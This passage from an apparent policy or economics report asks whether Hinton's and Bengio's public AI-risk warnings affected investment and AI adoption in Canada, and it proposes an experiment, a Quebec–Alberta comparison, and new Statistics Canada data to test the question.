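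No critic has named an investor Canada lost because of the warnings, but that is only weak evidence that they did no harm. Investors who decide against Canada rarely announce it, and may not know which of several doubts was decisive. Partners whom the warnings impressed are just as hard to identify. Without interviews or records of failed deals, the claim that Canada has a reputation as a scold remains anecdotal.

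### What would decide it

An experiment could measure the direct effect of the warnings fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign a large sample of business owners to see either a real interview with Hinton or Bengio or an unrelated story about science. They would offer everyone a free AI course or trial subscription and count who took it up over the next six months. A third group could see the same interview with the speaker presented as American, to test whether it matters that he is Canadian. The experiment would measure the effect of seeing one interview, but not the effect of years of headlines.

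Comparing Quebec with Alberta could help show whether the warnings had a cumulative effect on AI adoption. Bengio is far better known in Quebec, especially in its French-language press, than in Alberta, where the local laureate, Richard Sutton, thinks the warnings are baseless. If the warnings slowed adoption, Quebec firms should have fallen behind Alberta firms in the same industries after the spring of 2023, and the gap should have grown after each burst of coverage. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same firms over several years and measure how much coverage their owners saw.

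From 2027, Statistics Canada will publish new data on business use of AI through a programme called TechStat. The agency could make it easier to test whether the warnings slowed AI use by following a fixed group of firms and asking owners whether they think AI is dangerous. The new data can't recover what firms thought before Hinton left Google, so researchers studying the early years will have to rely on older surveys, which began asking firms the reasons for their decisions about AI only in 2024.
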